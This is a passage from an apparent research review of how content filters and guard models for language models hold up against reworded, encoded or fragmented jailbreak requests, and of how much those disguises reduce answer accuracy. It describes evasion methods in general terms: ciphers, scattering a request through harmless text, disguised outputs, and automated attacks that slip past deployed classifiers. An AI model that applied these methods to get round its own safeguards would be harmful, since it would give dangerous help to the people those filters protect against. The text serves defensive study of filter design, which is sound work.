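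| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

On this measure, the flip rate for answers first judged unsafe fell from 68% to 45% on average, which still leaves a lot of room for evasion. The rate for answers first judged safe rose for five of the six guards, so those five became slightly more likely to flag a harmless answer after someone reworded it.

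Pinneri and Louizos also tried four styles that were not in the guards' training data: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, the flip rate for confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards, but some other rates rose. For the larger Granite Guardian, the rate rose from 68.9% to 72.0% for ambiguous answers and from 18.9% to 26.9% for confidently safe ones. The rate for confidently safe answers also rose for both Llama Guards. Even before training, these styles caused far more false alarms than plain paraphrases, which had changed the larger Granite Guardian's verdict on only 0.06% of confidently safe answers.

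### Newer guard models

The six guards date from 2024, and the paraphrases were not optimized to cause errors. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer guards and used better controls but different measures.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided doubts about paraphrasing by adding a short fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. Some additions only changed the tone, while others made a new claim, such as that the material had a legitimate purpose. They counted how often a guard's originally correct verdict changed after the addition. As a baseline for random variation, they also counted how often its verdict changed when it was given exactly the same text again.

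Llama Guard 4, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, changed 1.7% of its correct verdicts after tone-only additions and 5.3% after additions that made a claim, compared with random variation of about 0.3%. The most effective addition, which claimed a purpose, made it pass 12.3% of the harmful answers it had caught, and nearly all of these errors recurred each time the researchers repeated the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was much less affected by the additions. None changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which was within its random variation of 1.5%.

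The claimed purpose changes the context but not the words, as in the two requests about the novel. The rules leave less doubt here, though. A harmful answer contains the same usable information whatever purpose someone attaches to it, so it should keep its label. People checked 100 of the changed verdicts from across the study and confirmed 90 as errors. The other ten involved mistakes in the original data set's labels.

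A guard's instructions can affect which differences it ignores. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, as a judge. With one set of instructions, the worst addition changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts on harmful answers. With a shorter set that told it to ignore tone and framing and consider only the harmful content, the figure was 1.7%.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that judge the actions of AI agents. Such a guard reads the user's request and the agent's record so far, then decides whether the next action is safe. The researchers reworded or translated the request and kept everything else identical. A person read every English rewording and every German, French and Turkish translation. As a control, the researchers also changed the spacing in ways no reader would care about. This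 changed 12.7% of one guard's verdicts, so a study without such a control could easily mistake noise for sensitivity to wording.

Rewording the request in English had little effect. It raised the share of changed verdicts above the control, averaged over six versions, by at most 1.4 percentage points for general-purpose models and by up to 3.5 points for guards built to judge agents. Typos added no more than about one point for any guard. Translation had a larger effect, especially for smaller models and less widely used languages. Among guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, it added an average of 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. The largest models' verdicts barely changed under the translations they were tested on.

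These figures are not comparable with the label flip rates of 36% to 75%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted each verdict separately, whereas Pinneri and Louizos counted a whole set of paraphrases as flipped if any one of them flipped. The agent guards could also rely on the action, which did not change. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave the same verdicts with the original requests as it did when the researchers removed them. Its stability is therefore little evidence of how well it would recognize a reworded request from the request alone.

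Newer guards can be much less sensitive to wording than those of 2024, but both studies used fixed sets of edits, with no attacker searching for the wording that works best. Neither measured how rewording a request affects the model that answers it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) did so for dual-use requests, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Across the models tested, about 25% of the sets of five paraphrases drew a mix of safe and unsafe answers, and another 21% drew only unsafe answers. So even when a reworded request passes the reader test, small changes in wording can affect whether the model answers safely.

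## What must still work when the input is a request to an AI model

Changing a few words in a request can change a model's answer, so whether an edited request still works depends on the answer as well as the wording. The guarded model must be able to recover the request from its edited form, and the answer must be correct and usable by the person who sent it.

Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe in a private shorthand. The model may misread the shorthand and describe a cake. It may read the shorthand correctly but give the wrong oven temperature. Or it may give a correct recipe in the same shorthand, which the person decodes incorrectly. A study that counts any response other than a refusal as a success would count all three.

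In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish how often a jailbreak gets any answer, how often that answer is correct, and whether it helps with the harmful purpose. They measured the first two using questions with known answers. The third is much harder to measure, because judging dangerous instructions takes expertise and even a correct answer may add nothing to what an internet search would find.

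Cunningham and colleagues kept the earlier standard of at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer as a stand-in for usefulness. But detail doesn't always match usefulness, because an answer may be worthless if it lacks one essential step and may be all the person needs if it lacks only background.

Since all three requirements must hold, the probabilities multiply:

P(working answer) = P(recovered) × P(correct, if recovered) × P(usable, if correct)

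A 90% chance at each of the three stages gives a 73% chance overall. A project that needed ten such correct answers would succeed about 4% of the time if the errors were independent and the person couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Someone who can check each answer, for example by running code, can keep asking until one works.

### A processor and a language model

A processor carries out exact instructions. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic consequences, and that there is no meaningful measure of program changes under which small changes have small effects.

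Programs can often still work after a random change. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, deleted, copied or swapped random pieces of code in 22 programs and ran each program's own tests. On average, 36.8% of the changes left a program that still passed, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. For example, swapping two steps that sort separate parts of a list doesn't affect the result. The figures depended only slightly on how much of the code the tests covered, so weak tests probably don't explain most of them. Still, nearly two-thirds of single changes made a program fail its tests. If changes acted independently, only about one program in 22,000 would still pass after ten.

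Language models usually fail more gradually. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged harmless questions and passages before giving them to five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting or replacing words reduced accuracy the most, followed by misspellings and then irrelevant sentences mixed into the text.

This tolerance doesn't depend on special training. Garg and Beck also trained a small model only on undamaged number sequences, and it could often continue damaged ones correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50% when they damaged 40% of a sequence. After further training on moderately damaged sequences, they had to damage 90% of a sequence before accuracy fell to 50%.

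A broken program often crashes, but a model that misreads a question may fluently answer a different one. Garg and Beck warn that such failures can be silent. Their simple classifier, which used the activations after the model's first layer, partly predicted these failures (AUC 0.78), but a user who sees only the text has no such warning.

Stronger models can understand more heavily altered text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters within every word of a set of math problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. The shuffling left the numerals unchanged, so the problems kept the values needed to solve them. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with disguised requests, where Claude Opus 4.5 could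 read some encodings that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

Another difference is that a processor runs any valid instruction, whereas a model may understand a request and still refuse it. A model's ability to understand disguised requests could therefore help the defender as well as the attacker, but only if the model refuses the harmful requests it recognizes. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect harmful intent in a model's intermediate layers, yet a change to how a later layer processed the same prompt could still reverse the refusal.

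### The four constraints applied to text

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues set out the four constraints on a problem-space attack in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), an early version of the 2020 Android paper. The constraints are available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing, and each works differently for a request than for a program.

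An attacker can transform a request in almost unlimited ways because a language model accepts any sequence of tokens, whereas an edited program must follow the rules of its file format or it won't load. Most token sequences, however, wouldn't get a useful response.

The attacker doesn't even need an original to edit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish attackers who must alter a given object from those who may submit anything that carries their payload. They put spammers and malware authors in the second group, and a person writing to a chatbot belongs there too. The attacker's problem is then to

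find any text z such that f(z) < t and U(M(z)) ≥ u

As before, f is the filter's score and t is its threshold. M(z) is the model's answer, U measures how useful that answer is to the attacker, and u is the lowest value of U the attacker would accept. If the filter also reads the answer, its score also depends on M(z).

The formula puts no limit on how far z may be from a plainly worded request. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why research on images has such a limit and research on jailbreaks does not. If a picture of a cat is replaced with a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" hasn't been fooled, so the edited image has to stay close to the original. But a harmful answer is a failure no matter what input produced it.

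Preserved semantics is harder to define for text than for programs. A program's behavior is well defined, even though no algorithm can compare every pair of programs. The meaning of a text has no comparable definition, so it can't be tested exactly. Liang and colleagues had a language model check their criteria for equivalence and gave it the correct answer to each question to make the task easier. This works for exam questions, but writing out the answers to dangerous requests would itself be dangerous.

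Nikolić and colleagues found a partial solution using math problems. They reworded harmless problems in dangerous-sounding terms so that a model would refuse them. To check that rewording hadn't spoiled a problem, they also made a version about harmless things such as unicorns, and kept the problem only if the model solved that version. This is closer to an effect test than a reader test because it checks whether the model can still do the task.

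Plausibility to a human matters little if nobody reads users' conversations with the model. Someone who disguises a request can put up with strange text, as people do when they knowingly read an altered pirate copy. Plausibility does matter if the company reviews suspicious conversations afterward, because strange text may attract a reviewer's attention.

Preprocessing here means normalizing text by correcting spelling, standardizing characters or translating a message before filtering it. A malware detector can safely delete code that never runs, but normalization can damage a harmless request, such as a question about a misspelling. If only the filter gets the normalized text, the filter and the model may receive messages with different meanings. If the model gets it too, normalization errors can make answers worse for ordinary users.

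### Why a user is always in the problem space

Someone who can only send text to a model can't carry out a feature-space attack on it, because the system computes the features from that text. They could use a similar model on their own computer to calculate an ideal feature vector, but they would still have to find text whose features come close to it.

Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that gradient-based searches are so inefficient for text that they come close to random search, and that people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Automation has since improved. The strongest attack in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study was automated, but it needed only black-box access, so it searched among real texts.

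Changing embeddings directly requires access to the model's internals. Developers have this access and use it for hardening. So does anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own computer. But that person can simply leave out the filter. They can also retrain the model or remove parts of it until it stops refusing, and Rando and colleagues list both as attacks that defenders now have to consider. A hosted model with a filter in front of it gives its users no such access, so experiments that perturb its embeddings mostly show how it would respond to inputs that no user can send. (Users who can attach images have finer control, because they can set each pixel separately.)

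### The argument that evasion ruins the payload

Malware research suggests an argument that filters offer more protection than their miss rates imply:

1. To evade a filter, an attacker must change what the filter reads.
2. Enough change to evade the filter damages the payload.
3. So successful evasion yields little of use.

Suppose a disguise gets past the filter once its strength reaches s₁ and makes the answer useless once it reaches s₂. The second step of the argument works only if s₂ ≤ s₁. If s₁ is lower, every disguise with a strength between the two evades the filter and still gets a useful answer. Strength may not be a single quantity, because the changes that affect the filter's score most may not be the ones that affect the answer most.

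Some attackers can skip the first step because they don't need to disguise any of their requests. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person can build something harmful from permitted parts, such as ordinary software functions that become malware only when combined. A filter that checks each message separately can classify every one correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

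A defender can reply that this approach requires the attacker to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. That helps against non-experts, although Glukhov and colleagues note that the model itself might supply the overall plan. They also recommend standard security measures, such as having the provider monitor what each user requests over time. A trial with a harmless project could test how much protection remains. One group of non-experts would receive only answers to separate, innocuous-looking questions, and another would receive direct help with the whole project. If both groups did equally well, the first premise would offer little protection.

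The second premise faces a more direct objection, because an attacker can change the filter's input without changing the question. Zhu and colleagues' strongest attack does this by adding text to the request, and the most capable model loses almost no accuracy. Glukhov and colleagues make the related theoretical point that transformed text keeps its meaning for any reader who knows how to reverse the transformation, however strange it looks to others. The damage a transformation does therefore depends on the reader's ability, and models are getting better at reading disguised text.

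The strongest counterargument is that disguises may still reduce a model's performance on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that disguises generally reduced performance more on questions that need more reasoning, and a preliminary test with a model working as an agent also showed a large drop. They suggest that handling a complex disguise may compete with the reasoning the task requires, but they did not test this explanation. Cunningham and colleagues also found that some disguises reduce a model's ability much more than others, which suggests that attackers can look for ones that do less harm.

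Zhu and colleagues found a disguise that evades a filter and preserves the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, which is enough to refute the second premise as a general rule. The filter it evaded reads answers as well as requests. The premise might still hold for long projects. To settle that, researchers would have to measure both evasion and loss of accuracy for the same disguises, on long tasks, with current models and filters.

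Even if both premises held, the conclusion might not follow, because a strong model can answer a disguised request better than a weak model answers a plain one. If B is a model's normal accuracy and τ is the share of it lost to the disguise, the attacker gets an accuracy of (1 − τ)B. With B = 60% and τ = 0.1, that is 54%. With B = 90% and τ = 0.3, it is 63%. So attackers can get better answers even as τ grows, if B rises quickly enough.

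In the defender's favor, average accuracy may overstate how much a model helps a non-expert, since one unnoticed mistake can ruin a whole project. An expert is more likely to spot the mistake but probably needed less help. Benchmarks that score each answer separately can't show how much these mistakes reduce the help people get. A better test would compare how far people get on a whole harmless project using disguised requests to a model, unrestricted access to it, or only a search engine.

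### Whether harmful requests have conserved features

The argument would be much stronger if every harmful request had a conserved feature, one that no edit could remove without ruining the answer. Tong and colleagues found such features in malicious PDF files and suggest that the idea may apply more widely.

Individual words are poor candidates for what an edit must preserve, because a writer can replace almost any of them. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) instead divides a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the surrounding instruction. In its theory, an attacker can change the query but not the concept, and the concept alone determines the range of possible answers. If changing the query alters that range, the paper treats part of the query as belonging to the concept, so the concept is conserved by definition. This doesn't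 give a filter a way to find the concept, since many different wordings can express it.

A model's activations may be a better place to look, because the model has to represent a request in order to answer it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives a harmless example, using 120 messages from people who wanted either a blunt evaluation or a chance to celebrate. A simple classifier could predict which response the person wanted from the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It succeeded even in a version of the test where a classifier using only the words did no better than chance.

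Harmful requests can leave a similar trace in a model's activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* used 500 randomly chosen harmful and harmless prompts to measure how far the activations pointed in a direction associated with harm. The average for harmful prompts rose from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless prompts stayed close to zero.

But rewording may weaken such signals. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks a model's activations into features that often respond to particular tokens. It compares disguised requests with versions that state the same harmful purpose openly. In Google's Gemma, the features associated with harm were less active for the disguised requests, possibly because the disguises replaced the harmful verbs. The features associated with refusal weakened even more.

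A classifier may also read a signal that the model doesn't need. Tong and colleagues counted a feature as conserved only if the malware stopped working without it. By the same test, a model's representation of a request as harmful is conserved only if the model couldn't answer correctly without it. The model may well be able to, because explaining how to do something requires representing the task but not necessarily the harm it could cause.

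*SafeDepth* offers some indirect evidence that a model's information about the task is at least partly separate from its information about harm. One experiment transferred part of a model's internal state from a harmful request to a harmless one. The model began to phrase its response as a refusal, but the response was still about the harmless task.

If requests to an AI model have a conserved feature, one that an attacker can't remove without making the request fail, it is most likely the task itself. It is still unknown whether all the wordings of a task that a capable model can follow produce a common pattern in its activations, and whether a filter could detect that pattern reliably. Researchers could look for such a pattern by collecting many disguised requests, keeping those the model still answered correctly, and checking what their activations had in common. Even if they found one,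 it might not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since a vaccine maker and an attacker may need help with the same task.

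## How much a disguised request costs the answer

The argument that evading a filter ruins the answer depends on how much accuracy a model's answers lose when someone jailbreaks it. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

Most jailbreak tests don't measure how much disguising a request worsens the answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations for mainly checking whether the model produced harmful content. One of its categories covers responses in which the model overlooks the malicious intent but writes about something unrelated, which is of no use to the attacker.

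### Harmless questions that a model refuses

To measure accuracy, Nikolić and colleagues needed questions with answers anyone could check, a model that refused to answer them, and a version of the same model that didn't refuse. Dangerous questions rarely have such answers, and outside researchers rarely have an unrestricted version of a commercial model. So they made models refuse harmless questions by instructing them not to discuss a subject, training them to refuse it, or rewording math problems in dangerous-sounding terms. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, refused 99.6% of math questions when instructed to and 95.5% when trained to. Models that refused one subject were about as accurate as before on others, so the refusals had not damaged their general ability.

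The five benchmarks used biology questions, school math problems and competition problems of increasing difficulty. The eight jailbreaks differed in how much they changed the question. Two were baselines that undid the instruction or training that made the model refuse. Three put other text around the question, and three used a language model to translate or rewrite it.

If B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, then

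jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. Refusals don't count, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The tax, the share of its normal accuracy that a model lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The baselines reduced accuracy little or not at all, which shows that a model can refuse a subject and still be able to answer questions about it well. Attacks that rewrote the question caused the largest losses. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school math problems, but under the worst attack it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, a relative drop of 91%.

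A wrong answer from a jailbroken model can look convincing. One problem asked how much more one worker would earn than another after 20 shipments, and the correct answer was 20 kilograms of goods. The model solved a harmless version of the problem, but when jailbroken into answering the dangerous-sounding version, it gave a detailed explanation that misapplied a worker's raises and arrived at 7 kilograms.

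Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. The loss of accuracy also did not rise steadily with the difficulty of the math. It stayed high for most attacks across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so a larger model gave the attacker no clear advantage in this test.

The most realistic test used Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose own safety training made it refuse most of the reworded problems. Two attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, which is still a substantial loss, though far below 92%.

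The largest drops in accuracy may come more from the edits than from the model. A program that rewrites a math problem can leave out a number or a condition, and no model can recover information that is missing from the question. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the rewriting model to keep the essential information unchanged, but a model may not follow such an instruction reliably. Where it failed, the edit did not preserve the problem's meaning, and a more careful attacker might have avoided the loss.

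### Two attacks on Claude Opus 4

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much less accurate Claude Opus 4 became under two attacks of a kind that had evaded Anthropic's earlier filters. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with the safeguards described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, the model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

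By the formula above, these are losses of about 56% and 34%. The losses are larger after correcting for guessing. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should get about 25% right. Opus 4 scored 49 points above that level without a disguise, 7 points above it under the first attack, and 24 points above it under the second. The first attack removed about 85% of this margin and the second about half. This correction is rough, since a model that misreads its instructions may give no valid answer and score below 25%.

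Two attacks are too few to estimate how much disguising a request typically degrades the answer. But because one attack degraded it less than the other, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find new ones that degrade it even less.

### Why stronger models lose less

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported a much larger test, with 28 jailbreaks, five benchmarks and five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking real safeguards, and the rest from academic papers. The questions were harmless and mostly about biology. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and without any jailbreak, and counted the best result in each case.

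The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and the average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks. WMDP Bio mainly tests recall, while CloningScenarios has questions about long laboratory procedures. The last column gives the average share of accuracy lost across all five benchmarks.

| Model | WMDP Bio | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
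| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% → 73.8% | 70.2% → 51.4% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% → 83.5% | 85.9% → 70.9% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 89.9% → 87.8% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

The loss shrinks with each row. The last two rows show the same model, so the drop from 11.4% to 7.7% comes from letting it reason for longer. No other model had this setting, and Haiku 4.5 might also have lost less with longer reasoning.

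Much of the trend depends on whether a model can decode the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the request into code. Zhu and colleagues found that, in three models' answers to GPQA Diamond, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). For any one model, many of the jailbreaks lowered performance only slightly, but the loss rose steeply once the codes became too hard for it. More capable models could handle more of the codes. The jailbreaks that left the question readable mostly lowered performance by less than 10% from Sonnet 4 onward.

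Being able to decode a question doesn't guarantee a good answer. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models struggle to reason when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even if they can translate the cipher accurately. In their own data, Zhu and colleagues found that the loss in answer quality tended to grow with the amount of text a jailbreak added (rank correlation 0.69). How improbable the text was, as measured by a model, made no significant difference, so a strange-looking disguise doesn't necessarily make the answer worse.

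These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that larger Llama models fared no better, but both could be right because the two studies used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues applied fixed templates and codes, which keep all the information in the question, so a more capable model can recover it. They left out attacks that use a language model to rewrite the question, which had reduced answer quality the most in the earlier study. The Llama models may also have been too similar in ability, or too weak, to show the trend.

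The two studies also define the loss differently. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but under a jailbreak it refuses half of them and gets 60% of the rest right. Nikolić and colleagues would ignore the refusals and report a tax of 25%. Zhu and colleagues would divide the correct answers by the total number of questions, which gives an accuracy of 30% and a loss of 62.5%. Refusals were probably less common in their test because the questions were harmless, but the percentages are still not directly comparable.

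### Reasoning, recall and longer tasks

To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark requires, Zhu and colleagues compared models' accuracy when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only one on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways. The math problems in the 2025 study showed no similar pattern.

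The 7.7% average loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking comes largely from CloningScenarios, where the jailbroken model lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four benchmarks was only 3.5%. Longer thinking raised the model's CloningScenarios score from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak but only from 62.7% to 73.2% with one, so the relative loss grew. The exact size of this loss is uncertain because the published scores are consistent with a test of just 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

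Real misuse would often take more than one answer, so Zhu and colleagues also tested an AI agent on open-ended biology tasks. The agent used tools and handed some of the work to other agents. It ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced this by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice benchmarks. One jailbreak reduced the agent's score by less than 2%, and another by about 76%.

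A filter that watches the whole task is harder to evade, because the agent has to keep up the disguise while it works. In this test, only 27.5% to 76.5% of the agents' turns stayed disguised, depending on the code, and a monitor could have read the rest. An agent that stayed disguised throughout might do even worse than the 40% loss suggests. But the test used jailbreaks adapted from ones designed for single questions, and a jailbreak designed for agents might reduce performance less. With 30 tasks for each jailbreak, the experiment supports the claim that long tasks can be harder to disguise, but it can't show how much of the difference will remain.

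### Whether a defender can count on the loss

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In it, a developer might argue that jailbreaks are tolerable because they make the model's answers less helpful. Zhu and colleagues advise that a risk assessment should not assume this unless someone has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

Their main evidence is that one automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful test prompts while reducing the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The other jailbreaks were closer to what defenders hope for. Most rarely got past the classifier, however much they reduced accuracy. One evaded it 84% of the time on two of the three models but reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some complex codes evaded it between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third.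 Without the automated attack, the results would suggest a real trade-off between evading the filter and getting a good answer, but a trade-off that holds for most attacks offers little protection if an attacker can use the exception.

The researchers measured evasion on 25 harmful biology prompts but accuracy on harmless questions, and they assume that this accuracy carries over to harmful ones. They counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block as evasion, which could include exchanges in which the model itself refused. The study therefore doesn't directly show how often the attack produced a correct answer to a harmful question.

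Multiple-choice questions probably make the tax look smaller than it would be in practice. A model that has only partly understood a question may still recognize the right option, and for five of the ten ways of asking, a second message gave the options in plain text. Someone seeking dangerous help has no options to list and needs full, readable instructions, whereas the benchmark needed only a letter. The 2025 study used math problems that required the model to produce a number, so guessing helped little, and it found much higher taxes.

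Counting only the best of ten attempts also favors the attacker, because an attacker without an answer key can't tell which answer is right. No one way of asking was best more than about 20% of the time, and using the same one throughout would have lowered most scores by several points. But an attacker could practice on harmless questions first, so the best result is a reasonable estimate of what a patient attacker might achieve.

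Other limits of the study could make the tax look larger than it would be for a determined attacker. The researchers used existing jailbreaks without adjusting them to preserve accuracy. They also averaged the loss over all 28, but an attacker would look for one that worked and reduced accuracy only slightly. The effect of the choice of models is less clear. All five came from Anthropic, and Zhu and colleagues expect other model families to follow the same trend but didn't test any.

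### Loss of accuracy and gain over other tools

A small loss of accuracy can remove much of a jailbreak's benefit. If an attacker already had unrestricted use of a model as good as Sonnet 4.5, unrestricted access to Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking would add 18.2 points to their accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Jailbroken access would add 13.1 points on average, about 72% of that gain. On CloningScenarios, unrestricted access would add 30.3 points and jailbroken access 6.5, only about a fifth as much. For an attacker with no good alternative, the jailbroken model's 73.2% on CloningScenarios would be a large gain.

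Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks similarly gives a jailbreak a low score for capability gain if weaker, widely available models can do the same thing (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In a later draft, unreliable output also lowers the score, because an attacker who needs expertise to pick out the good answers is still doing the work the model was supposed to do. The draft gives the example of a jailbroken model discovering Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability. The gain would have been large in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would be zero today, when every scanner detects it, even though the model's answer would be just as accurate.

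There is little public evidence about models newer than Opus 4.6, and no one appears to have repeated the test of 28 jailbreaks on Fable 5 or its successors. The closest case came in June 2026, when Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had a strong interest in this result, since the Amazon report had led the US government to impose export controls that took Fable 5 offline. The comparison suggests that this bypass gave an attacker little new, but it doesn't show whether the jailbreak made Fable 5's answers worse.

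## Filters that read the answer and the model's internal state

Some disguises get past a filter and barely affect the model's answers, so defenders have looked for filters that don't depend on the wording of the request. Malware researchers had a similar problem with programs that hide their own code, and partly solved it by watching those programs run.

### Static and dynamic analysis

In static analysis, a detector reads a program without running it. This is fast and safe, and it covers code that would rarely run. But a malware author can encrypt the malicious code and attach a short routine that decrypts it when the program starts. A static detector can then read little besides the routine, and some harmless software uses similar routines to save space or prevent copying.

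In dynamic analysis, the detector runs the program, usually in a sandbox, and records its actions, such as changing files or opening network connections. A processor can't execute encrypted code, so the program has to decrypt its payload in memory before the payload can run. The detector can also search memory for the decrypted code.

Content filters have developed in the same direction:

| What the filter reads | Closest counterpart in malware detection | What may still get through |
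|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Reading a program's code | A request that the model can interpret but the filter can't |
| The answer | Recording a program's actions | An answer that makes sense only with the prompt |
| The prompt and answer together | Comparing the actions with the code | Help spread over several exchanges that each look harmless |
| The model's activations | Searching memory while the program runs | A request whose purpose the model itself has misjudged |

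An output classifier has an easier job than a malware sandbox in one way. A sandbox usually runs a copy of a program for a few minutes, and malware that detects the sandbox can wait until it reaches a real computer. An output classifier monitors the actual exchange, so the model can't give a harmless answer during a test and the harmful one later.

In another way, filtering a model's answers is harder than detecting malware, because an answer does harm only after a person uses it. It can therefore leave the system in a disguised form that the person decodes later. Malware that encrypts someone's files does its harm through the encryption itself, which is hard to disguise.

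### Why the model's own understanding might help

An attack works only if the model gives a useful answer, which requires the model to interpret the request correctly. Its activations must then carry information about the task, and its answer must contain the help that the attacker wanted. A filter that reads the answer and the activations therefore has access to evidence of the attack even when an edit hides the request's meaning from a prompt filter.

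The filter may still fail to recognize that evidence. If the answer is also in code, a separate classifier has to decode it, and classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard, to keep running costs down. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 can read some encodings that Haiku 4.5 can't, and Anthropic has built classifiers from Haiku models. A classifier can learn to block anything that looks like a code, but then it will also block harmless uses of codes. A probe avoids part of this problem because it uses the larger model's interpretation of the text.

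The argument is weakest when the attacker hides a request's purpose but not its technical content. If the model misclassifies a dangerous request as ordinary research, its activations may reflect that mistake. A probe could still react to the subject matter, but real researchers ask about the same subjects.

### The classifiers of 2025

The Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 already read both prompts and answers, but separately. Sharma and colleagues generated the training examples from written rules. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permitted explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers on both permitted and forbidden subjects. The researchers then had these texts translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreaks, and prompted a model to devise new attacks. This was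 hardening in the problem space, because every training example was real text.

The output classifier learned to predict, from each part of an answer, whether the whole answer would be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with the label y, the main part of the training loss was

L = error(y, p₁) + error(y, p₂) + … + error(y, p_T)

where p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. The classifier worked better when p_t was the highest probability so far instead of the latest one. That matches how the system uses it, since a single score above the threshold ends the answer. An answer classifier can't interpret a private code that only the prompt explains, so the researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set one up.

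In the bounty program that tested a prototype, no participant got answers to all ten dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. No participant got more than six answers with detail similar to the unrestricted model's. One report looked like a complete success because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

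The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, built from a smaller model and trained on chemical weapons, refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It needed 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model. The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals was measured on this version, but the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so the two results aren't evidence that one system was both robust and practical.

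### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed weaknesses in classifiers that read prompts and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through harmless-looking material and having the model reassemble them. Attackers could also get past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made no sense without the prompt.

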